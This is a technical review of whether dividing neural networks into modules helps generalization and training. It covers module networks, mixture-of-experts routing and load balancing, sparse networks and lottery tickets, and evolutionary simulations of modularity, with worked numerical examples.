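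Bahdanau and colleagues also connected the same three modules in a chain. The first module received the image and the first object's name, the second received the first module's output and the second object's name, and the third received the second module's output and the relation. Even when each object had 18 partners in training, this network did little better than guessing on new questions, and worse than networks with no division into modules. A plausible reason is that the first module has to pass on everything the second will need. If A always appears with B in training, the module for A can learn to pass on only the position of B. Giving all three modules direct access to the image raised the chain's accuracy to about that of the general-purpose networks.

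So a designer who knows which modules to use but not how to connect them may be better off with a monolithic network. Bahdanau and colleagues next tested whether training could choose between the tree and the chain. They gave the network an initial probability of using the tree, which gradient descent then adjusted. They tried two kinds of module. In a Residual module, all the weights depend on the word the module receives. In a Find module, the weights are the same for every word, and the word only strengthens or weakens the units' activity. The table gives the error on new questions.

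| Initial probability of the tree | Residual, 1 partner | Find, 1 partner | Residual, 18 partners | Find, 18 partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.89% | 47.54% | 3.99% | 5.11% |
| 50% | 1.64% | 0.78% | 0.19% | 0.17% |
| 90% | 0.16% | 0.41% | 0.12% | 0.11% |

Networks that started with a 10% probability of using the tree usually failed. With more modules, the starting probability would be much lower because there would be a vast number of possible arrangements. When the Residual network started at 50% and had one partner per object, its probability of using the tree rose only to 56%. Both arrangements can fit the training answers, so minimizing the training loss does little to raise the probability of the one that generalizes.

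In another test, Bahdanau and colleagues fixed the tree but let each module learn which words to attend to. With one partner per object, the network's error rate was 27.2%. With two partners, nine out of ten runs were almost perfect, and with 18 partners all of them were. Encouragingly, a little more variety in the data was enough to make the modules learnable. MAC also sometimes learned the right division without a designer specifying it. In 3 of 15 runs on the hardest version, its error rate was only about 0.5%, and in the successful runs one of its units focused on the first object's name and another on the second's.

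Even the tree's accuracy on new pairs depends on the images. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) changed the images so that each contained only the two objects in the question, which meant that each object shared its training images with only one other object. With the tree, accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8% to 84% for Find modules and from 99.96% to 88.5% for Residual modules.

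D'Amario and colleagues mainly studied how finely to divide a network. They used handwritten digits that varied in identity, color, size and brightness, and withheld most of the 450 possible combinations from training. Networks could have one image-processing module for everything, one for each group of questions (such as all questions about color), or one for each separate question (such as whether the digit is red). Dividing by group gave the best accuracy on new combinations and the undivided design gave the worst, with gaps between designs of up to about 15 percentage points. In two of the tasks, the results were similar with ten times as much data, so the finest division did not do worse merely because each module saw too few examples.

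D'Amario and colleagues then applied the idea to CLEVR-CoGenT, a test with computer-drawn scenes in which cubes and cylinders swap colors between training and testing. They took an existing module network that used one image-processing module for all questions and gave it eight, one for each group. Accuracy on new combinations rose from 73.2% to 77.3%, but accuracy on familiar ones fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. Accuracy rose from 40% to 52% on questions about an object's shape, but fell from 89% to 79% on questions about whether two shapes were equal. Extra parameters probably don't explain the gain, because they would not normally lower accuracy on familiar combinations. The finer division seems to have traded accuracy on familiar combinations for accuracy on new ones, so a benchmark that tested only familiar combinations would have shown only the drop.

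### Recovering hidden parts

In these experiments, the designers either supplied the arrangement of modules or let the network choose between two. *Modular meta-learning* (Alet, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2018) studied robotics tasks in which the input does not indicate the right arrangement, such as predicting how an object moves when a robot pushes it or predicting a moving person's next posture. The network had about ten modules and could combine them differently for each task, for example by adding the outputs of two modules or feeding one module's output into another.

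Their method alternates between two steps. The first proposes a random change to a task's arrangement of modules and always accepts it if the error falls. If the error rises, the method accepts the change with probability exp(−increase/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during training. An increase of 0.1 has a 37% chance of acceptance at T = 0.1 but less than 1% at T = 0.02. The second step improves the modules by gradient descent. Early on, each module serves in many arrangements and stays general. As the temperature falls, the arrangements settle and the modules specialize. Alet and colleagues needed the randomness because always taking the best current arrangement got stuck in poor solutions. For a new task, the method could keep the modules and search only for an arrangement. It predicted better from a few examples than a monolithic network with about as many total parameters.

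That a search sometimes succeeds does not reveal when the data contain enough information to recover the parts. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, answered this for networks whose modules are sets of weights. To perform a task, such a network adds up its modules in the proportions the task requires:

W = z1·Θ1 + z2·Θ2 + ... + zM·ΘM

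Each Θ is a module, and each z is the amount of that module. A "teacher" network of this kind generates the training answers, and a "student" must reproduce them without being told the modules or the amounts. Schug and colleagues proved that, under three main conditions, a student that fits the training tasks perfectly will handle every combination of modules. Every module must appear in training, the training combinations must connect all the modules, and the student must have the same number of modules and hidden units as the teacher.

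The condition about connections is surprising because a student can see every module in training and still fail on new mixtures. Suppose there are six modules and the training tasks mix modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. The student will probably fail on a mixture of 1 and 6. The order of hidden units in a network is arbitrary, so the student may store modules 1 to 3 with the units in one order and modules 4 to 6 with the units in another. Mixtures within each group still work, but adding module 1 to module 6 combines weights that belong to different units. Training on mixtures of modules 3 and 4 as well forces both groups into the same order, and the student can then perform all 15 pairs and every larger mixture.

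The more modules there are, the smaller the share of possible combinations that training needs to cover. For 100 modules there are 4,950 possible pairs, but 99 well-chosen pairs connect all the modules, and three random mixtures of each of those pairs are enough. However, the theorem assumes unlimited examples of each training task. Schug and colleagues found that with limited examples, the amount of data needed grew unfavorably with the number of modules. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach the solution.

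In their experiments, the modular students did well on new combinations, while two monolithic designs failed, one that refitted only its last layer to each task and one that refitted all its weights from a shared starting point. When Schug and colleagues left one module out of the training tasks, the modular students did worse than the monolithic ones. The modular students also did poorly when every training task used a single module, since such tasks contain no information about how modules combine. The simplest tasks of Mittal and colleagues likewise used one rule per example, so they could not have tested generalization to new combinations.

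Students slightly larger than the teacher trained better, but when modules were either fully on or off, students with more than twice as many modules or eight times as many hidden units as the teacher recovered the parts noticeably less well. This is a problem in practice because designers usually make networks larger than necessary to help them train.

A student that satisfies the theorem may still have modules that are hard to interpret. It recovers the teacher's modules only up to a linear transformation, so each of its modules may be a blend of several of the teacher's. The student can still perform every combination by weighting its modules to undo the blending, but a person who inspected a blended module would not find that it does one distinct job.

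In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how a network's shape affects the parts it learns. They used small networks that draw a picture by calculating the color at each position. The pictures came from Picbreeder, a system in which people select images they like and an evolutionary algorithm modifies the networks that draw them. The evolved networks contain separate, reusable features, whereas networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures usually scatter such features over many units. Even with the evolved wiring, retraining recovered the features only partly.

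Do and colleagues measure compositional structure by changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still shows, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the answer is yes. They trained a dense network, repeatedly removed units that behaved almost like another unit in the same layer, and retrained what was left. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343. These networks scored at least 0.05 on all three test pictures, and more with better training methods. Networks cut to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored 0, so the pattern of the connections mattered, not only their number. The score also peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell quickly when the network had fewer or more layers.

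Do and colleagues explain the peak by counting solutions. A network with too few layers cannot combine the parts in steps, while extra layers or units add many more ways to draw the picture without separate parts. They argue that at the best size almost any solution must be compositional, but their formula does not support this because it gives only an upper limit on the share of compositional solutions. For seven parts with two inputs each, the best size is three layers of 14 units, and the formula limits the share to less than two in a billion. The argument may help explain why compositional solutions are rare, but it does not explain why training would find them.

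Their method for predicting the best depth from a picture's complexity is also rough. Its margin is six layers either way, wider than the three layers either way over which they showed the peak. The score measures the effect of disturbing the weights and involves no new inputs. When a single network had to draw three pictures, the separate features disappeared. The study is evidence that depth and wiring affect whether separate parts form in small drawing networks, but it doesn't establish that those parts improve generalization.

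### From artificial tasks to real ones

Artificial tasks are good for showing that a failure is possible. Bahdanau and colleagues' chain proves that correct modules can do harm when they are badly connected, and no result from a larger network can overturn that. The sizes of the gains are much harder to generalize, because they depend on the researchers' choices. Mittal and colleagues trained their networks on fresh examples at every step, so their experiment could not detect the data savings that sample complexity theorems predict. They also used generic training settings without tuning them for each design, and always provided exactly as many modules as rules.

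Real tasks rarely come with the arrangement of modules that made the visual module networks succeed. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues applied the original grammar-based method to longer questions in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017), and the arrangements it produced often left out essential parts. For the question "What material is the big purple cylinder?", none of the proposed fragments mentioned a cylinder. Networks can learn to predict the arrangement, but according to Bahdanau and colleagues, the early ones needed several thousand correct arrangements to start from.

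When the parts of a task are unknown, learned modules can also fit the training data without learning patterns that generalize. *Modular Networks* (2018) reports that on image classification, a network that learned to select its modules reached higher training accuracy than the non-modular baseline but did not generalize better.

The artificial tasks are also designed to withhold some combinations from training, and the advantage of built-in structure depends heavily on how many are withheld. In Bahdanau and colleagues' test, MAC's error fell from 13.7% with one partner per object to 9.2% with two and 0.5% with 18, with the same number of training examples throughout. A varied dataset can thus provide much of the benefit of a correct division. Schug and colleagues mention that language models trained on large amounts of general text had already overtaken many architectures designed for compositional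 generalization. The case for enforcing a division is strongest where data is hard to collect or important combinations are rare, as in Alet and colleagues' robotics tasks, provided the designer knows the parts and how they connect.

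## Does dividing a network make it easier or harder to train?

Suppose two tasks share a single weight w. The first task makes up 99% of the training examples and needs w = 1, while the second makes up the other 1% and needs w = −1. With squared error, the loss is 0.99(w − 1)² + 0.01(w + 1)², and gradient descent settles at w = 0.98. The error on the first task is then close to zero, while the error on the second is almost as large as if it had no training examples. This is an example of interference, in which a change that helps one task harms another because both depend on the same parameter. Giving each task its own weight removes the interference in this example.

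### A rare skill behind a common one

A larger network has room for both tasks, so the conflict need not be permanent, but it can still delay learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained networks to take two numbers, x and y, and output their squares. The number x varied in every example, but y was zero in 99% of them, so squaring y was the rare task. A task counted as learned once its mean squared error fell below 0.001. In almost all of 100 runs with an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 200 units, the rare task took at least about twice as long to learn as the common one.

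Liu and colleagues then split the network into two unconnected halves, one for x and one for y, each with hidden layers of 100 units. In most runs, the two tasks now took about equally long to learn, even though the split network had half as many weights (20,400 against 40,800). However, the test of the rare task was lenient. If the error was averaged over all examples, a network that always output zero for y would already have had an error of about 0.002.

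The delay comes partly from the training rule. Most practitioners use Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales the step for each parameter. A more extreme method related to Adam uses only the sign of each slope and moves every parameter by the same amount. Suppose the common task contributes slopes of 0.9 and −0.6 for two parameters, and the rare task contributes −0.05 and −0.04. The sums are 0.85 and −0.64, which have the same signs as the common task's slopes alone, so the rare task has no influence on the step. It gains influence only when the network has nearly learned the common task and that task's slopes have shrunk. Under plain gradient descent, both tasks influence the step from the start, but the network learns the rare task slowly because its slopes are small. In Liu and colleagues' simplified model, the time needed to learn the rare task under plain gradient descent grew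 in proportion to the task's rarity, whereas under the sign rule it was never more than about twice the time needed for the common task.

When many skills differ greatly in frequency, a shared network learns them one at a time. If every parameter moves at the same speed, a skill that uses n parameters improves at a speed proportional to √n. In a shared network, each of s skills uses all n parameters, so the total time is proportional to s. A split network gives each skill only n/s parameters and learns it √s times more slowly, but it learns all the skills at once. A hundred skills would take 100 units of time in the shared network and 10 in the split one. In simulations, the split networks had a higher loss at first, because they gave rare skills as much capacity as common ones, but a lower loss later.

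This calculation assumes that the skills are independent and that the designer knows how to separate them. Sharing can also speed up learning when one skill builds on another. In another experiment, a network had to compute whether the number of ones was odd or even among bits 1 and 2, among bits 3 and 4, and among all four. It began to learn the third task right after mastering the other two. When the third task used four unrelated bits, the network learned it much later. A separate module for the third task would probably not have had this advantage.

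### Labeling the intermediate steps

The parity problem, deciding whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even, is a standard example of a task that gradient descent fails on. In the hard version, the answer depends on a hidden subset of the d input bits. A network that has found only some of those bits does no better than guessing. For example, if the relevant bits are 1, 2 and 3 and the network has found only bits 1 and 2, bit 3 still reverses the answer half the time.

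Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that the gradient contains almost no information about the hidden subset. Write each answer as 1 or −1. With squared error, the slope for a weight is the average, over all inputs, of

(output − answer) × (effect of the weight on the output)

Only the answer depends on which subset is hidden, so the useful part of the slope is the correlation between the answer and the effect of the weight. There are 2^d possible subsets, and the answers for any two of them are uncorrelated. The effect of the weight cannot correlate strongly with many of these answers, because its squared correlations with all of them add up to at most its own average square, G². Averaged over the possible subsets, the squared correlation is therefore at most G²/2^d. With 30 bits, that is less than a billionth of G².

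The gradient is therefore nearly the same whichever subset is correct, and changing the architecture cannot fix this. In the paper's experiment, once d reached about 30, a network with one hidden layer still did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

A second experiment compared training with and without labels for the parts of the task. Each input was a set of small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the answer was the parity of the slopes. The network had one module that scored each image and another that combined the scores. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues labeled only the final answer, the network learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 training steps. When they also labeled the slope of each image, 2,500 steps were enough for every set size they tested.

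Both versions had the same two modules, matched to the task, so the right architecture was not enough. The labels for the first module made the difference. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute the failure to the weak gradient and rule out local minima, which are poor solutions that no small step improves. At the start of training with three images, the useful part of the gradient was so small compared with the random variation between examples that rounding errors could hide it.

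Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that labels for partial results can make parity learnable. In their version, the task is to find the parity of half of the d input bits. The labels give the parity of each pair of these relevant bits, then of each pair of pairs, and so on. If the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the first pair is odd and the second is even, so the total is odd. Each result depends on only two earlier values, so every step is easy to learn and has a strong gradient.

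The network produces these results in sequence, using each as an input for later steps. During training it receives the correct earlier results, and in testing it uses its own. Errors can accumulate, but only by addition, so if each of 15 steps is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the final answer is wrong in at most 1.5%. Wies and colleagues showed that with the intermediate labels, the number of training steps grows polynomially with d instead of exponentially. They also trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models. On 32 bits, a transformer had learned nothing after more than two million steps without intermediate labels, but it learned the task easily with 14 of them per example. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) uses the same hierarchy of two-bit parities.

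The proof used a single recurrent network with the same weights at every step, so the benefit came from dividing the task and did not require dividing the parameters. Some parities can be learned without labels for the intermediate steps. The proof that learning is hard without them covers gradients averaged over all inputs, and gradient descent on individual examples can learn parities from specially constructed starting weights. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that ordinary training can also succeed when few bits matter. With 3 relevant bits out of 50, there are only 19,600 possible subsets. The main practical obstacle to using labels is that someone has to know the intermediate steps. Wies and colleagues extended their theorem to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, but only with a label for every step, and they leave open whether a few labels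 would be enough.

### Training the parts separately

A designer who has labels for every step can also train each module separately and assemble the network afterward. Castillo-Bolado, Guerra-Artal and Hernandez-Tejera (2019), in *Modularity as a Means for Complexity Management in Neural Networks Learning*, did this for sorting lists of digits. Their network imitated selection sort, which repeatedly compares two positions in the list. A control module chose the next operation, and other modules moved two position markers or swapped the digits they marked.

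They compared training the modules separately with training the assembled network as a whole, so their "monolithic" network contained the same modules as the modular one. Its loss even included labels for the correct choice of operation. Separate training was faster by orders of magnitude, even when they added up the training times of all the modules. Joint training has to pass the gradient back through the whole sorting process, which takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the list's length.

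But the jointly trained network generalized better to lists longer than those in training, and its accuracy fell more slowly as the lists grew. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues suspect that separate training generalized worse because of its extra conditions, which included random noise in the inputs and a requirement that outputs lie close to 0 or 1. They also found that the joint gradient was larger and more varied, and suggest that it can capture relations between modules. A learning rate five times higher cut the time for separate training by more than half and slightly improved its results on long lists. The study doesn't isolate these possible causes, so its evidence for the speed advantage is much stronger than its explanation for the loss of generalization.

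Training parts of a network separately can also remove the gradient. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* describes a parity problem for a network whose layers can each multiply at most two values. If the first layer trains alone, nothing it can compute correlates with a parity of more than two bits, so its gradient is zero. Later layers can combine the first layer's outputs into longer products, and in small experiments, training all the layers together solved the problem. Dividing the training therefore helps only if each part has a target it can make progress on by itself.

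### How a router collapses

In all these experiments, the designer decided which module did which job. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router trained alongside the experts determines this instead.

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with n smaller or equally large ones, the experts. For each token x, the router calculates a score for every expert and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In top-k routing, only the k experts with the highest probabilities run. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write the output as a gated sum like that of Mittal and colleagues, but over the selected experts only:

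y = sum over the k selected experts of p_i · E_i(x)

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i and p_i is its probability. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so top-2 routing runs the first two experts and outputs 0.64·E_1(x) + 0.24·E_2(x). Some designs rescale the selected probabilities to add up to 1, which would give 0.73 and 0.27 here. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes this rescaling in its definition. Many models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router.

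The experts that do not run use no computation, but they also learn nothing from that token, so a small early advantage can turn into collapse. Suppose there are two experts, A and B, with top-1 routing. For simplicity, each outputs a single adjustable number, and the correct answer is 1 for every token. Both outputs start at 0.2. By chance, the router's score for A is 0.1 higher than for B.

The probability of A is then 0.525, so A processes every token. The output is 0.525 × 0.2 = 0.105, which is too low. Gradient descent raises the output by increasing both A's number and A's probability, the latter by raising A's score and lowering B's. B's number doesn't change because B did not run. With a step size of 0.5, training proceeds as follows.

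| Steps taken | Probability of A | A's number | B's number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.525 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.547 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.367 |
| 2 | 0.599 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.608 |
| 3 | 0.644 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.805 |

After three steps, A has a squared error of 0.04. Routing a token to B instead would give an output of 0.07 and a squared error of 0.86. Routing to A is now the better choice, although the two experts were identical at the start.

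One expert is enough for this task, so the collapse only wastes B. Real text contains many kinds of tokens, and a second expert could be useful for some of them. But B is untrained, so A may do better even on tokens that would suit B after training. A real router can score each kind of token differently, which gives B some chance of keeping a share of the tokens. Collapse still occurred in the controlled tasks of Mittal and colleagues.

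*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) separates this learning problem from a computing one. Large models keep their experts on different processors, so when the router sends most tokens to a few experts, some processors sit idle while others cause delays. A router also adds difficulties besides collapse. A limit derived by He and colleagues on the error of mixture-of-experts models includes one term for learning the experts and another for learning the router. In their analysis, routing helps when the router divides the inputs into regions that match those where different experts do well. A router with linear scores can draw only flat boundaries, which may not fit those regions.

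### Forcing the router to share the work

The usual protection against collapse is a load-balancing loss, which designers add to the main loss with a small coefficient:

n · Σ f_i · P_i

Here n is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that it gives to expert i. With four experts and even top-1 routing, every f and every P is 1/4, and the loss is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the loss is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4.

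The fractions f_i are based on counts and change in jumps, so gradient descent cannot use their slopes. It adjusts P_i instead, and the slope for each P_i is proportional to f_i, so the busiest experts lose the most probability. The loss can still be a weak signal. In the example with two experts, A receives every token after three steps, but its probability is only 0.644, so the loss is 2 × 0.644 = 1.29, compared with 1 for perfectly even routing.

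*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that routing tokens evenly does not always minimize the load-balancing loss. Suppose 60% of tokens go to expert A, each with a probability of 0.51, and 40% go to expert B with a probability of 1. The average probabilities are 0.306 for A and 0.694 for B, so the loss is 2 × (0.6 × 0.306 + 0.4 × 0.694) = 0.92, compared with 1 for even routing.

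More importantly, experts can be used equally without specializing. Random routing would give them all the same mixture of tokens, so nothing would push them to learn different things. Good specialization can also be uneven. If 70% of the training text is prose and 30% is code, a router that sends each to its own expert has a balancing loss of 2 × (0.49 + 0.09) = 1.16, and the penalty pushes it to send some prose to the code expert. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) shows that a common variant of the loss, which adds up the squares of the average probabilities, has its only minimum at exactly equal use, and concludes that such losses hinder specialization.

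The conflict is worse if the designer calculates the loss on small batches. A batch of only code should go entirely to the code expert, but this gives a loss of 2, the same as total collapse. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by balancing over many documents at once. In *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) keep a running average of the router's probabilities over past batches and penalize experts according to that average. A batch of code can then use one expert heavily, as long as other batches make up for it.

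Another method, loss-free balancing, replaces the extra loss with a bias added to each expert's score when the router selects experts. After every batch, the bias goes up by a fixed small amount if the expert received fewer tokens than average and down by the same amount if it received more. If that amount is 0.01 and the scores themselves don't change, the gap of 0.1 between A and B would close in five batches. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a balancing loss interferes with the gradient of the main task, while the bias directs tokens to underused experts without affecting that gradient.

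Removing the interference has not reliably improved the models. Chen and colleagues compared the three methods in language models with 986 million active parameters and 16 experts, two of which ran for each token. The table shows percent accuracy on the MMLU exam.

| Balancing method | 32 sequences per batch | 512 sequences per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 41.96 | 42.74 |
| Loss-free | 41.58 | 42.46 |
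| Running average | 42.88 | 43.18 |

The running average improved on the standard loss by 0.92 points with small batches and 0.44 points with large ones, as one would expect if balancing within each small batch does harm. Experts trained with the running average also showed sharper preferences for particular kinds of text, with slightly uneven loads. The differences in accuracy are small, and loss-free balancing slightly beat the standard loss on a Chinese exam in the same study.

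Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, found a larger disadvantage for the loss-free method. Models with 10.3 billion total parameters averaged 66.25% over seven benchmarks with the standard loss and 64.31% with the loss-free method. Like Chen and colleagues, they were promoting their own method, but they tuned the loss-free baseline separately and gave it larger batches.

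Their own method addresses a different weakness: an expert can receive plenty of tokens and still handle them badly. During training, the method gives more weight to errors that pass through the experts with the highest losses. It raised the average to 67.67%. The balancing loss still helped in a smaller model, where removing it from this method lowered the average from 55.23% to 54.48%.

Teng and colleagues also forced the router of the smaller model to use the experts it ranked in the middle instead of its first choices. The loss rose from 3.19 to 7.25 with standard training and from 3.18 to 7.07 with their method. Experts in a balanced model are therefore far from interchangeable, and their method only slightly reduced the harm from misrouting. The balancing methods largely solve the problem of idle experts, but they give the router no information about which expert a token should go to.

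### When connections are missing from the start

A designer can avoid routers by building the division into the architecture, leaving out the connections between modules. A missing connection receives no gradient, so training cannot restore it even if it would be useful. Research on sparse networks shows how much harm this can do, although most of these networks have no modules and their missing connections are chosen at random.

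The usual way to get a good sparse network is to prune a dense one: train it, remove the weights closest to zero, gradually or all at once, and continue training the rest. In *Rigging the Lottery*, Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019) compared pruning with several alternatives on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The sparse networks kept 20% of the weights of ResNet-50, a standard image network.

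| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense, all weights | 76.8% |
| Sparse, pruned during training | 75.6% |
| Sparse, connections move during training | 74.6% |
| Smaller dense network of similar size | 72.1% |
| Sparse, fixed random connections | 70.6% |

The network with fixed random connections did worse even than a small dense network with about as many weights. Limited capacity alone cannot explain this, since the pruned network was just as sparse. *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks* (Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) looked for the cause by examining how the loss changes along paths between different settings of the weights. In a sparse network with the connections that pruning had selected, the loss fell all the way along a straight path from the starting weights to the good solution, but gradient descent still ended at a worse one. The study found no downhill path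 from that worse solution to the good one within the sparse network, but it did find one when the missing connections were temporarily restored. Connections that the finished network does not need can therefore help training reach a good solution.

Sparse networks can train well from the start if they have the right connections and starting weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, pruned trained networks and then reset the remaining weights to their initial values. On small image tasks, the resulting networks, which they called winning tickets, had less than 10% to 20% of the original weights but matched the original accuracy in a similar number of steps. With new random weights, the same sparse networks learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy. For larger networks, Frankle and others later had to reset the weights to values from early in training instead.

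Winning tickets do not replace dense training, because one has to train the dense network to find them. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020) found that they largely relearn the solution that pruning had already reached, which may explain their success. Adnan and colleagues (2025) attribute winning tickets' failure from new starting weights to the arbitrary order of hidden units, the same obstacle that Schug and colleagues met when they combined modules. New weights lead the network toward a solution in which different units do the corresponding jobs, so the old connections no longer fit. Accuracy improved significantly when the connections were reordered to match the new weights.

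The method in *Rigging the Lottery* avoids a dense training run by moving connections during training. At regular intervals, it removes the active weights closest to zero and adds the same number of missing connections where the loss has the steepest slope. This closed about two-thirds of the accuracy gap between the fixed random network and the dense one. Training five times longer raised accuracy to 76.6%, almost matching the dense network, and took about as many arithmetic operations as one dense training run. The real saving is smaller on ordinary hardware because processors handle scattered connections inefficiently.

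More recent versions do better on some tasks. *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs to perform as fully connected* (2025) reports that transformers with 5% of their connections beat fully connected ones on two translation tasks, and that language models needed 30% for the corresponding result. A designer who fixes the boundaries between modules in advance can't correct a bad choice in this way, and people who train weight-sparse transformers to make them readable have the same problem.

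## Do evolution and brains show that modularity pays?

Brains, cells and genomes are modular to some degree, and people who favor modular networks often cite them as evidence. The biological argument contains four separate claims. Modules may speed up adaptation, because evolution can change or recombine one part without disturbing the others. They may limit damage, because an injury or random error in one part leaves the rest working. They may reduce forgetting, because an animal can learn a new skill in one module without overwriting an old skill in another. Or they may merely reduce the number and length of connections a brain needs.

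If brains are modular mainly because neural wiring takes a lot of space and energy, their modularity is no evidence that modules improve learning. Several studies suggest that evolution has come close to minimizing the total length of this wiring. But as Béna and Goodman point out, brains also keep some features that use a great deal of space and energy, such as long-range connections and a core of densely interconnected neurons, which seem to be needed for processing information.

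Researchers simulate evolution in small networks because they can't rerun an animal's evolution with wiring that uses fewer resources. The computer starts with a population of random networks and scores each one on a task. It makes more copies of the networks that score higher, randomly mutates the copies, for example by adding a connection or changing a weight, and repeats the cycle for thousands of generations. Unlike gradient descent, this process never calculates which change would help.

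### Goals that change

Kashtan and Alon proposed in 2005 that modules evolve under "modularly varying" goals, which change over time but combine the same subproblems in new ways. In one experiment, evolving logic circuits had to compute (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w), and every 20 generations the goal switched between this and (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w). The circuits developed a separate part for each XOR and adapted quickly after each switch. Circuits that evolved toward a fixed goal were usually not modular, and modular circuits lost their modularity once the goal stopped changing.

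Switching between goals can separate a network's parts, as an example with two weights shows. The network's output is a·x1 + b·x2, and the right answer is always 1. The first goal's only input is (1, 1), so any weights with a + b = 1 are correct. The second goal's only input is (1, −1), so any weights with a − b = 1 are correct. If both weights start at zero, the nearest solution to the first goal is a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, which uses both inputs. After the switch, the nearest solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which uses only x1 and satisfies both goals, so later switches require no change. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, used an exactly solvable model to explain why modules form quickly under such goals.

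Changing goals can also speed up the search. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) counted the generations a random population needed to reach a given goal. In some cases, the population needed far fewer generations when the goal varied along the way than when it stayed fixed, and modularly varying goals gave the largest speedup.

Later work found that the effect depends heavily on the details. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found that the effect weakened when the goals changed too slowly, and they doubt that many natural environments change in this modular way. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) alternated the target patterns of gene activity in a simulation of hosts and parasites. Modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters,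 or in a variant where only half of the genes took part.

Whether modules evolve also depends on the type of mutation. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found that modules rarely evolve when mutations add a random number to a connection's strength, but do evolve when mutations multiply the strength by a random number and the goal is modular. Multiplication tends to keep weak connections weak. If a connection between two modules has a strength of 0.01, multiplying it by 1.5 gives 0.015, but adding 0.5 gives 0.51, and the modules are no longer separate.

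### A cost for every connection

Clune and colleagues asked whether penalizing connections alone could cause modules to evolve under a goal that never changes. Their networks received input from an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each half counted as objects, and the correct answer was yes only if both halves contained one. A network could detect the left and right objects separately and then combine the results, but the task did not require this.

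In one condition, selection depended only on performance, the share of the 256 possible pixel patterns that a network classified correctly. In the other, selection also favored networks with a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of their connections. Connection cost affected selection only 25% of the time, to keep performance more important. Each condition had 50 runs, and each run evolved 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

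| Median result, unless noted | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both halves" to "either half" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either half" to "both halves" | 222.5 | 12 |

The difference in accuracy is only about five patterns out of 256, but the difference in adaptation is much larger. To test adaptation, Clune and colleagues used only networks that already performed perfectly, so neither group had a head start. Getting 50 such networks for "both halves" took 320 runs without the connection cost and 110 with it.

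The connection cost must have improved performance by helping the search, since any network that evolved with the cost could also have evolved without it. Clune and colleagues looked for the best network at every combination of modularity and cost. They found perfect networks in many places, including among high-cost, non-modular designs, but the lowest-cost perfect networks were modular. With selection for performance alone, many populations stayed in high-cost regions that did not contain the best solutions. The cost pushed populations toward smaller networks, which have fewer weights to tune. In a modular network, a mutation on the right side is also less likely to disrupt a left side that already works.

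The best non-modular design may be better than the best modular one, and Clune and colleagues accept that engineers generally expect this. Their result is about what a search finds in limited time. Several controls support their explanation. Replacing connection length with a random number as the second objective did not give the same benefit, but replacing it with the number of connections did. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not produce sparse or modular networks, so selection for fewer or shorter connections was necessary.

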